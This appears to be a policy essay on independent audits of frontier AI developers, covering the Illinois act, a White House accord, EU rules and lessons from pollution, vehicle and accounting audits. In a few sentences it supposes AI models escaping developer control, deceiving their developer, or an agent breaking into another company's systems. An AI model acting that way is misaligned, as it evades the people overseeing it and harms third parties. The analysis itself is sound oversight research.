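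The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which the model tries things and gets rewards for success). A common approximation for the first stage of training is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens needs about $7.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is under the line. If the developer then spends $4 \times 10^{25}$ on reinforcement learning, the total comes to $1.12 \times 10^{26}$ and the model is covered.

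Starting on January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The act defines these as foreseeable risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than \$1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have contributed to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The audit therefore does not cover unfair hiring tools.

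The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the weights from theft, and how it handles risks from using its models internally. The audit duty begins on the same day as the framework duty, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Every year the developer must hire a third party to check its compliance. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

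The Illinois General Assembly specified the subjects that a framework must cover but left the developer to decide how much risk is too much, so the developer writes much of the criterion for its own audit. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a safety committee will approve every release after seeing the results of tests of whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. The auditor could check each of the year's releases for the committee's signature and the date of the tests. If the developer promises only to "consider appropriate testing", the auditor has little to check.

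The auditor's report must contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over them. It must also describe any material departures from the requirements and the reasons for them, the audit's methods, the information reviewed, and the conflicts of interest of the people involved. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material is missing and why, as far as those same concerns allow.

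Even the state's officials are entitled only to the redacted report. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently expected that they might get one some other way.

The attorney general can seek up to \$1 million for a first violation and up to \$3 million for each later one. Violations include not having an audit, not publishing the required documents, and not following the company's own framework. For the smallest company the act covers, with revenue just over \$500 million, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2% of its annual revenue, which is unlikely to worry any company. A published report that a company broke its own safety promises could cost it more, especially if customers or courts take notice, but private citizens can't sue under the act itself.

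Most of the Illinois act takes effect a year before its audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the effective date as January 1, 2027, and from then on a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the state. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public may not see the first report until well into 2028 or later.

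Incidents don't trigger an extra audit. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, but the definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody dies or is hurt as a result. If an agent breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody, that probably doesn't count unless the damage is enormous or the agent deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The state may therefore never hear about some of the near misses that an auditor would most like to know about.

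### What the computing threshold misses

When Illinois passed its law, $10^{26}$ operations looked like a reasonable marker for the most capable models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed on December 4, 2026, that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so these models would remain below the threshold under the Illinois definition.

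Anthropic could still have to undergo an audit, because one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and a commenter on the same post notes that the largest Claude models may well exceed it. But the framework has to apply only to the developer's *frontier models*, so an auditor could find Anthropic fully compliant without having to examine how it handled most of the models it released. A developer whose models all stay below the $10^{26}$ threshold would need no audit, however capable they were.

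As training methods improve, dangerous models become more likely to fall below the law's computing threshold. Suppose that a certain level of ability takes $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations today and that the requirement halves every year. After two years it takes $0.75 \times 10^{26}$, which is below the threshold. A model with that ability would be just as dangerous as before, but the law would no longer apply to it. The definition also doesn't mention computing that a developer uses to generate artificial training data or to let a finished model think for longer, both of which can make a model more capable.

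Anthropic itself considers the threshold too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, company co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that $10^{26}$ alone can miss capable models, and that reliance on it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic had called the number a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has proposed $10^{25}$. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. Anthropic deserves some credit for arguing for more regulation of itself, although a rule that caught only its rivals' less efficient models would be hard to defend.

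A lower threshold might cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 for $10^{26}$. The second range may be too high, because outsiders have tended to overestimate the computing used for Claude. The number of models matters less for a law like the one in Illinois, because the revenue test would still exclude small companies. A lower threshold would mainly give the auditors of large developers more models to examine.

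The computing power used to train a model has two advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas tests require a trained model, and the estimate doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it as a first filter, with evaluations and risk assessments to determine what the developer must then do. The paper also advises regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

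The other measures also have weaknesses. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. It tracks ability more directly than the amount of computing does, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a developer could make a model much better at writing code or solving science problems without changing its pretraining loss. Test scores would capture those abilities, but developers can choose when to run the tests and how hard to try. A law could sensibly use several triggers, requiring scrutiny of any model that exceeds a modest computing threshold or performs well enough on agreed tests.

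Applying a legal threshold requires knowing the company's figure, whichever measure the law uses. Developers usually keep their computing totals secret for competitive reasons, and Anthropic's disclosure was an exception. In Illinois, the company must decide for itself whether it needs an auditor, and only it has the records to show whether it does.

### The White House accord

At the federal level, companies have so far made promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Trump described it as "morally binding", and its steps are voluntary, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber,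 Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
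2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

Large companies organize their financial controls in much the same way, with internal auditors, an external auditor and an audit committee of the board. But the external auditor of a company's accounts works from accounting standards and also considers whether the controls are well designed. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether controls operate as the company intended, so a company that intended them to do very little could pass. The words "or evaluator" weaken the promise further, because a firm that tests a model may never look at how the company makes its decisions.

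None of the accord's four layers requires publication, and the auditor reports to a committee of the board. Investors in a listed company can at least read the auditor's opinion on its accounts. A board that receives a worrying report on a model might act on it, but the public could not know whether it had.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls attention to a "giant loophole" (the headline's phrase) and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assurance services and so would gain from stricter requirements. The question is still fair, because "independent" means little in an agreement that lets each company interpret the word.

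The original accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each of the six companies is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

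The auditor is due a month before the standards. An auditor who starts at the beginning of January may find no settled standards to check the controls against, but could use the first weeks to learn how the company works and might persuade it to write checkable standards. But the companies have set no date for finishing an audit. A company could keep its December promise by signing a contract, and it could be a long time before anyone learned whether the auditor had found anything.

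One advantage of the accord over the Illinois act is speed. Its deadline for hiring auditors comes a year before the state's duty begins, and it doesn't depend on how much computing a model took. If the six companies choose demanding auditors and publish the findings, Illinois will have some experience to build on in 2028. The accord leaves open the possibility that Congress will later turn its steps into law.

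### Congress and the European Union

Congress has not yet required AI developers to undergo independent audits. Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2, is one of the proposals for a federal law. Illinois already allows a developer to comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's act, but only if the state has designated it as a substitute. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits of how developers assess catastrophic risks and report incidents, on terms at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A voluntary accord would presumably not be enough. Congress could also override state laws altogether, in which case the federal law's own provisions on outside assessment would matter much more.

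The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold and the same as Anthropic's proposal. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has comparable capabilities, so the EU, unlike Illinois, can cover models that reach those capabilities with less computation.

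The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but it lets a provider's own staff do this. The code of practice that providers can sign to show compliance does call for independent external evaluators, except when a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the provider can't find anyone qualified. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

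None of this is an annual audit by a third party. The Commission's experts could be more formidable than a private auditor because the company doesn't choose them, but they come only if the Commission sends them. A separate EU law does require regular independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Cooley sees Illinois as part of a general shift toward outside verification. For frontier models, Illinois goes further than the EU by requiring every large developer to have an audit, but the EU covers more models.

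### Objections to making audits compulsory

Not all frontier developers oppose legal mandates. Anthropic wants a lower threshold. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed using the framework that California, New York and Illinois largely share as the basis for a national standard. But companies facing such laws raise several objections, some better than others.

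Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the companies that Illinois covers. If a thorough audit cost \$2 million, it would take 0.4% of the revenue of a developer that earned \$500 million, but 20% of the revenue of a company that earned \$10 million. That is a good reason to exempt only small companies. However, the exemption would let a new company with rich investors and few customers train a very capable model without an audit. Audits also have costs beyond the auditor's bill, such as the time engineers spend finding and explaining records. These could be considerable, especially if several states adopt slightly different rules.

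Trade secrets are a more serious matter, because a developer's training methods may be worth far more than the audit costs, and an auditor who works for several developers could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Illinois allows on-site reading, limits on notes and confidentiality agreements, which banks and defense contractors also use. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but slow the auditor's work. METR's experience suggests that the harder conflict is over publication. Anthropic showed METR the sensitive evidence but kept most of it from readers. A law that compels a company to open its files to an auditor can still leave the public with a report that is mostly conclusions.

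Companies also worry that audit findings will be used against them. Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and suggests that they review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. For the public, much of the reason to have an audit is that a bad report can hurt the company. But if every frank memo about a risk could end up in court, employees may write fewer of them, and the auditor will have less to read. Lighter penalties for problems that a company finds and fixes itself would help, though some careless companies would be punished too lightly.

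Of the objections to audits, the lack of standards troubles supporters most. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which, as BABL AI acknowledged, algorithm auditing does not yet have. Part of the answer is that auditors in other fields have long-established rules for drawing samples, keeping records and handling conflicts of interest, and most of those rules apply just as well to a developer's release decisions. But "standards" can also mean how safe a model should be before its release, and nobody has agreed on that. Without that agreement, an auditor can still work, but can report only whether a company kept its promises.

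The history of finance and aviation is a good reason not to wait for standards before starting audits, as long as readers understand how little the first audits establish. If a company can present a clean report as proof that its models are safe, when the auditor checked only that the company followed a vague framework, the public may be worse informed than before.

A legal requirement can also change what a company wants from its auditor. A company that volunteers for an audit to win customers' trust has some reason to hire a strict auditor, because a lenient one wouldn't convince them. If it needs a report only to satisfy the law, it will be tempted to hire the cheapest auditor who will sign. The main advantage of a legal requirement is that it reaches companies that would never volunteer, but those companies also have the most to gain from a lenient auditor. Illinois forbids companies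 under its requirement to make payment depend on the result, but lets them choose the auditor.

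## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result will want to be rehired, and a developer that dislikes one report can hire a different auditor for the next.

Suppose that an honest report would cost an auditor \$500,000 in future fees from an offended client. If the auditor shades the report and gets caught, it pays a \$2 million penalty. Where $p$ is the chance of getting caught, honesty is more profitable only if

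$$p \times 2{,}000{,}000 > 500{,}000,$$

which means that $p$ must be above 25%. Now suppose that the auditor's firm also stands to lose \$4 million in consulting work for the same client. An honest report then costs it \$4.5 million, and $p$ would have to be above 225%. Even certain detection wouldn't make honesty pay. If the client has no say in the auditor's future work, an honest report costs nothing, and the slightest risk of detection is enough.

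Toffel (2017), in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, identifies the same two temptations, keeping the client and selling it other services. Few auditors would deliberately calculate what they gain by giving in, but they may be biased without doing so. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite work by Max Bazerman and others, who suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An auditor who wants to keep a client may sincerely come to believe that a suspicious number has an innocent explanation, and penalties do little to deter people who think they are being honest.

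### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution control board. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing a false report. They could audit a plant for at most three years in a row.

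The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (\$480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

In 2009, working with the board, the economists randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. The 240 plants in the comparison group kept the old system. For the other 233, four things changed over the next two years:

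1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

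Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges back-check some plants in the comparison group, whose auditors did not expect it. These auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 41% were. The auditors had also reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit lets a plant pass and is easy to invent. Some very clean plants were also given such readings, presumably because their auditors had not bothered to measure.

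Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The new system cut that by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. So the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

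About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The board's penalties help explain this pattern. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading more than 10 times the limit, but in under 10% of cases when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest audit was therefore unlikely to lead to a severe penalty for a plant slightly over the limit.

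The average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had reason to think the readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimated benefits of \$7,300 per plant against costs of \$1,300, but the benefit estimate rests on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

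### What the trial can and cannot credit

The trial tested all four changes as a package, because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher pay and still invent the readings. If back-checks were the only change, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because plants would choose whom to hire. The imaginary auditor with \$500,000 at stake would still slant its report if it faced a 20% chance of a \$2 million penalty, because that penalty would cost it \$400,000 on average.

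There is weaker evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and back-checks. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests that the bonus helped, but nobody had randomized it, and the estimate assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. Auditors in the comparison group also reported more accurately after a surprise back-check at one of their plants. The Gujarat trial did not isolate the effect of random assignment or of central payment, so it does not prove that auditors' pay should come from a common fund.

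The trial is strong evidence that the old safeguards had failed and that the same firms behave differently under different rules. It convinced the board. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes new guidelines from 2015 that require random assignment, and J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that somebody must double-check the auditors' work. It is less clear whether the gains last, because the trial ran for only two years and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

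For algorithms, the back-check may be the easiest part to copy. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the auditor's tests on a saved copy of the same model, or recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from the original data. Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 firms available in the first year, but only a handful of organizations could examine a frontier developer today, and the result of a random draw among three of them would be easy to anticipate.

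### When testers compete for customers

Car owners who need an emissions certificate, like the plants in Gujarat, want to pass, and most of the harm from a false pass falls on other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. Most were garages that also did repairs, so a grateful customer could be worth thousands of dollars a year in later work. Facilities with more competitors nearby had higher pass rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. New facilities, which had few regular customers, were especially lenient.

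The effect in New York was tiny, however. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) found in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that one more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, from a base of 93%. They found a much bigger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. Using over 15 million inspections of older cars, they followed the same cars and companies as new competitors arrived. A new competitor raised the overall pass rate at existing companies by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, which roughly halved the failure rate. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the competitor opened, presumably because the existing companies were already building a reputation for passing cars easily.

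The jump was largest where one company had previously been the area's only inspector, and further competitors added little. That could explain the result in New York, where most facilities already had competitors and had little room to become more lenient. Barahona and colleagues also found about 20% more fine-particle pollution at nearby monitoring stations, which is surprisingly large for a change in test results. They recommend letting companies bid for the right to be an area's only inspector. If that is politically impossible, the government could assign each driver to a company and charge a fee for switching.

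Chile's drivers could not improve their reputation by passing a strict test. A developer that needs a report only to satisfy the law is in a similar position, and having more auditors to choose from makes it easier to find a lenient one.

### Familiarity and expertise

Auditors who return to the same client learn where to look, but they may also get friendly with the people they are supposed to check. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, examined nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before, when the factory paid for the audit, and when the audit team had less experience, had less training, or was all male. Factories may have fixed some of the violations found on earlier visits, so a shorter list on a return visit does not by itself prove that the auditors were lenient.

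The findings on experience favor keeping the same auditor, while the findings on return visits favor changing auditors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor new to a frontier developer finds 50% of its serious problems and reports 90% of those, so readers learn about 45% of the problems. After three years, the auditor understands the company better, finds 80% and reports 80% of those, so readers learn about 64%. After 10 years, it finds 85% but has become so comfortable that it reports only half of those, so readers learn about roughly 43%. If this pattern is roughly right, changing auditors every year would be almost as bad as never changing them.

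American rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years, but the audit firm can stay. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of making companies change firms as well, but Congress did not adopt the idea in its 2002 reform. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should stay for more than one year where they need a long time to learn a client's books.

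Rotation also solves only part of the problem. It weakens an auditor's tie to a particular client, but an auditor who must leave one plant still needs others, and they may hire it because they have heard that it is easy to please. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were inventing readings.

### Enron and the 737 MAX

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron from its creation in 1985 until it collapsed in 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen \$25 million for the audit and \$27 million for other work. Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep such a risky client. They decided to, and one noted afterward that the fees could reach \$100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off its Enron work after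 Enron complained.

Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated several years of profits, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. Staff at Andersen, its auditor, had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all of its 85,000 employees.

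Enron's \$52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm was risking its whole business for very little. But the partner in charge of the audit and his Houston office depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. The simple calculation therefore has to use the gains and losses of the people who make the decision. A large audit firm's reputation protects readers only if the firm lets people like Bass overrule the partner who needs the client. Congress responded by restricting the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit and creating a board to oversee auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, though a committee of the board of directors now has to do the hiring.

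Boeing could not choose who approved the 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The aircraft needed approval from the FAA, a public agency, but the FAA had authorized Boeing to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing employed the people who did this checking, and in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who responded perceived undue pressure, according to a congressional investigation.

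In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn about the plane did not know this, and they agreed to leave the system out of the manual. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the officials.

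Andersen had the records and expertise to audit Enron properly, but its fees gave it a strong reason not to use them. The FAA officials had no fees to protect, but they relied on Boeing for the information they needed. Paying Andersen from a public fund might have helped Enron's shareholders. Changing who paid the FAA probably would not have saved the passengers, because an independent inspector with the same incomplete description of MCAS could also have approved it. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and prohibited companies from interfering with those employees' work.

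### Two audits of hiring software

Pymetrics, which used games to screen job candidates, paid for its 2020 audit through a grant to Northeastern University, where the auditors worked. The paper that reported the results had eight authors, four of whom were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive. The audit mostly confirmed that the company's fairness tests worked as it said they did, and did not examine whether the games predicted job performance.

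The researchers disclosed that Pymetrics had paid them and defended the arrangement. They thought that companies would not open their code to outsiders who were only hostile. By their account, the two sides had agreed on the scope in advance, the payment did not depend on the findings, and the company could not stop them from publishing. These terms remove the most obvious pressures, and a university team with salaried professors depends less on the next contract than a small audit firm does. But Pymetrics still chose the team and agreed to the questions. Its chief executive also co-wrote the report, and readers might reasonably want one written without that involvement.

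HireVue sells software for assessing candidates in video interviews. In January 2021, it announced the results of an audit it had hired ORCAA to do. ORCAA was founded by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for her criticism of algorithms. HireVue quoted the conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." The audit covered only one kind of assessment, for people early in their careers, and readers had to accept HireVue's terms to see the report.

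ORCAA can defend its narrow scope on principle, because it holds that an algorithm's fairness can be judged only for a particular use. A test that treats new graduates fairly, for example, may disadvantage older applicants. The problem was the publicity, which made a finding about one use sound like a finding about HireVue's products in general. Even a scrupulous auditor can do little about that once the client controls the report. Requiring HireVue by contract to publish the whole report, with its scope on the first page, would have helped more than hiring another auditor.

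### Frontier developers and their evaluators

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, Garcia and Siegel Singh complain that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on AI companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. They contrast this with crash tests of cars and audits of public companies. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because public companies also select their auditors. They also leave out government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

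The White House accord will probably lead to more auditors being chosen by the companies they audit. It has no rules on conflicts of interest, so a developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls to judge whether those controls work. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start.

Some evaluators avoid fees. In 2025 METR said that it had not taken money from AI companies for its evaluations, although it had accepted free access to models and computing credits. That removes the \$500,000 from the calculation, but the evaluator still depends on developers for access. An organization that exists to study the most capable models has little to do without that access, so its staff might hesitate to publish something that could end it, even if they were indifferent to money.

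The donors who pay instead have attracted criticism too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has put a great deal of money into AI safety. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the 12 organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote the open letter on embedded evaluators, belong to a single network of donors and former colleagues. One METR board member was a founding adviser to another member organization, Transluce. The head of a third, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and had worked for a philanthropic fund.

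These ties would bias a report in different directions, though critics tend to treat them as one problem. A former OpenAI adviser might be too kind to OpenAI. Donors who believe that AI could destroy humanity are unlikely to want a report that plays down the danger, and may prefer one that exaggerates it. This second bias would be more useful to the public than Andersen's because it gives the auditor a reason to look hard, but developers could fairly object to it. Overlapping careers are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts. These ties are a good reason to have evaluators with different funders check each other's work, but they do little to discredit any particular finding.

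### Changing who chooses and who pays

An audit system can separate the auditor from the auditee in several ways, each of which deals with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | The auditee can't shop for leniency | The regulator may choose badly, or have few auditors to choose from |
| A pooled fund pays | No single auditee controls the fee | Auditees may still choose the auditor or limit access |
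| Rotation | Auditor and auditee have less time to become friendly | A lenient reputation still wins new clients, and expertise is lost |
| Public inspectors | The inspector needs no clients | Politics, low salaries and dependence on the company's information |

Assigning auditors and paying them from a pooled fund work best together. If a fund pays but the developer chooses the auditor, the auditor still wants to be chosen again. If a regulator assigns the auditor but the developer negotiates the fee, the developer can offer too little for thorough work. To prevent this, Gujarat set a fee that covered the cost of the measurements.

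Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit, with advice from industry and civil society. Having a non-profit in charge would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. The fund would define who counts as an independent assessor, for example by requiring experience in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and strong internal security, and would approve assessors' methods. Whoever wrote those rules would therefore have considerable influence over the assessments. If the developers financing the fund could threaten to stop paying, they could collectively regain the power over assessors that they had lost individually.

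The evidence for public inspectors is suggestive. Barahona and colleagues mention an older California study in which state officials, who had no customers to keep, failed more than twice as many cars as private testers did. Public AI inspectors would have a harder task than measuring exhaust fumes, and a government that wants its country's developers to stay ahead might also prefer mild findings.

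### Public or private auditors

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) tried to work out which audits of advanced AI a government should do itself. They compared nine American audit systems in industries such as aviation, telecommunications and finance, and divided each audit into three tasks: designing it, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies assessed only the auditors.

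The procedure drawn from these cases has three steps. The first is to ask how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the information is sensitive, checking the company's claims is costly, the risks are uncertain, and a failure would hurt outsiders. The more critical the audit, the more it needs someone independent of the company, which means a public body or an auditor appointed by one. The second step is to ask who already has the staff, expertise and access, or could acquire them. Efficiency matters more when the audit is less critical. The last step is to match auditors to tasks.

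Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, especially tests that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could run tests that need only black-box access and check companies' governance and security, as they already do in other industries. In a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU, the public body might need hundreds of employees. Public money and industry fees would fund it.

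This division of labor is sensible, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded who does the auditing in each industry and did not measure how well it works. They assume that an audit system is effective when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's risks. The 737 MAX casts doubt on that assumption. Aviation is their example of heavy public involvement, yet the agency had handed much of the detailed work to the manufacturer. A government can be formally responsible for all three tasks and still see mostly what the company shows it.

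Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, because they doubt that governments alone would have enough technical expertise, staff and flexibility to keep up with frontier developers. If one auditor lacks the necessary range of skills, several could form a consortium. A publicly backed body would oversee the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard contracts, so that a developer can't shop for easier terms. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. They want urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, but would not delay audits until one is found. Several of the paper's many authors work for organizations that assess AI systems or might sell such services, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These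 authors know the work better than most people, and some of their employers would gain from a system that relies on private auditors.

Despite their different emphases, both papers favor private auditors under public supervision for much of the work. They differ mainly on the most sensitive tests. If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, Stein and colleagues would want government staff present for the tests, partly because the information is itself dangerous. Brundage and colleagues would let a private auditor do the work under tight security. The argument for public testers is strongest here because governments already have weapons experts with security clearances. It is much weaker for checking whether a release committee followed its own procedures, since an experienced private auditor could soon do that.

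The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse, a new federal body that would accredit private auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits, so that developers would not choose their own. Garcia and Siegel Singh say the proposal responds partly to two Supreme Court cases, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, which they expect to erode federal agencies' ability to provide neutral technical oversight. Private auditors would supply the expertise that agencies may lose. But the clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight, so if political pressure can influence an agency, it can also influence how the clearinghouse assigns auditors. Once there are enough auditors, assigning them by a published random procedure would leave less room for interference.

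Another weakness is that developers would choose whether to join and pay the fees. In Gujarat, plants were legally required to file an audit, yet about 30% filed none in each year of the trial. A developer with something to hide has little reason to join a system that would assign it a stricter auditor than it could hire. Customers or insurers might make membership worthwhile. Otherwise the clearinghouse would need a law like the one in Illinois, but without the developer's right to choose its auditor.

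## Who is competent to audit and who checks the auditors

Assigning auditors at random stops a developer from picking a lenient one, but it doesn't help if the auditors on the list don't know what to look for. The Illinois act requires only that an auditor have experience working with experts in frontier safety. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the act describes "a profession that does not exist."

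### Five kinds of skill

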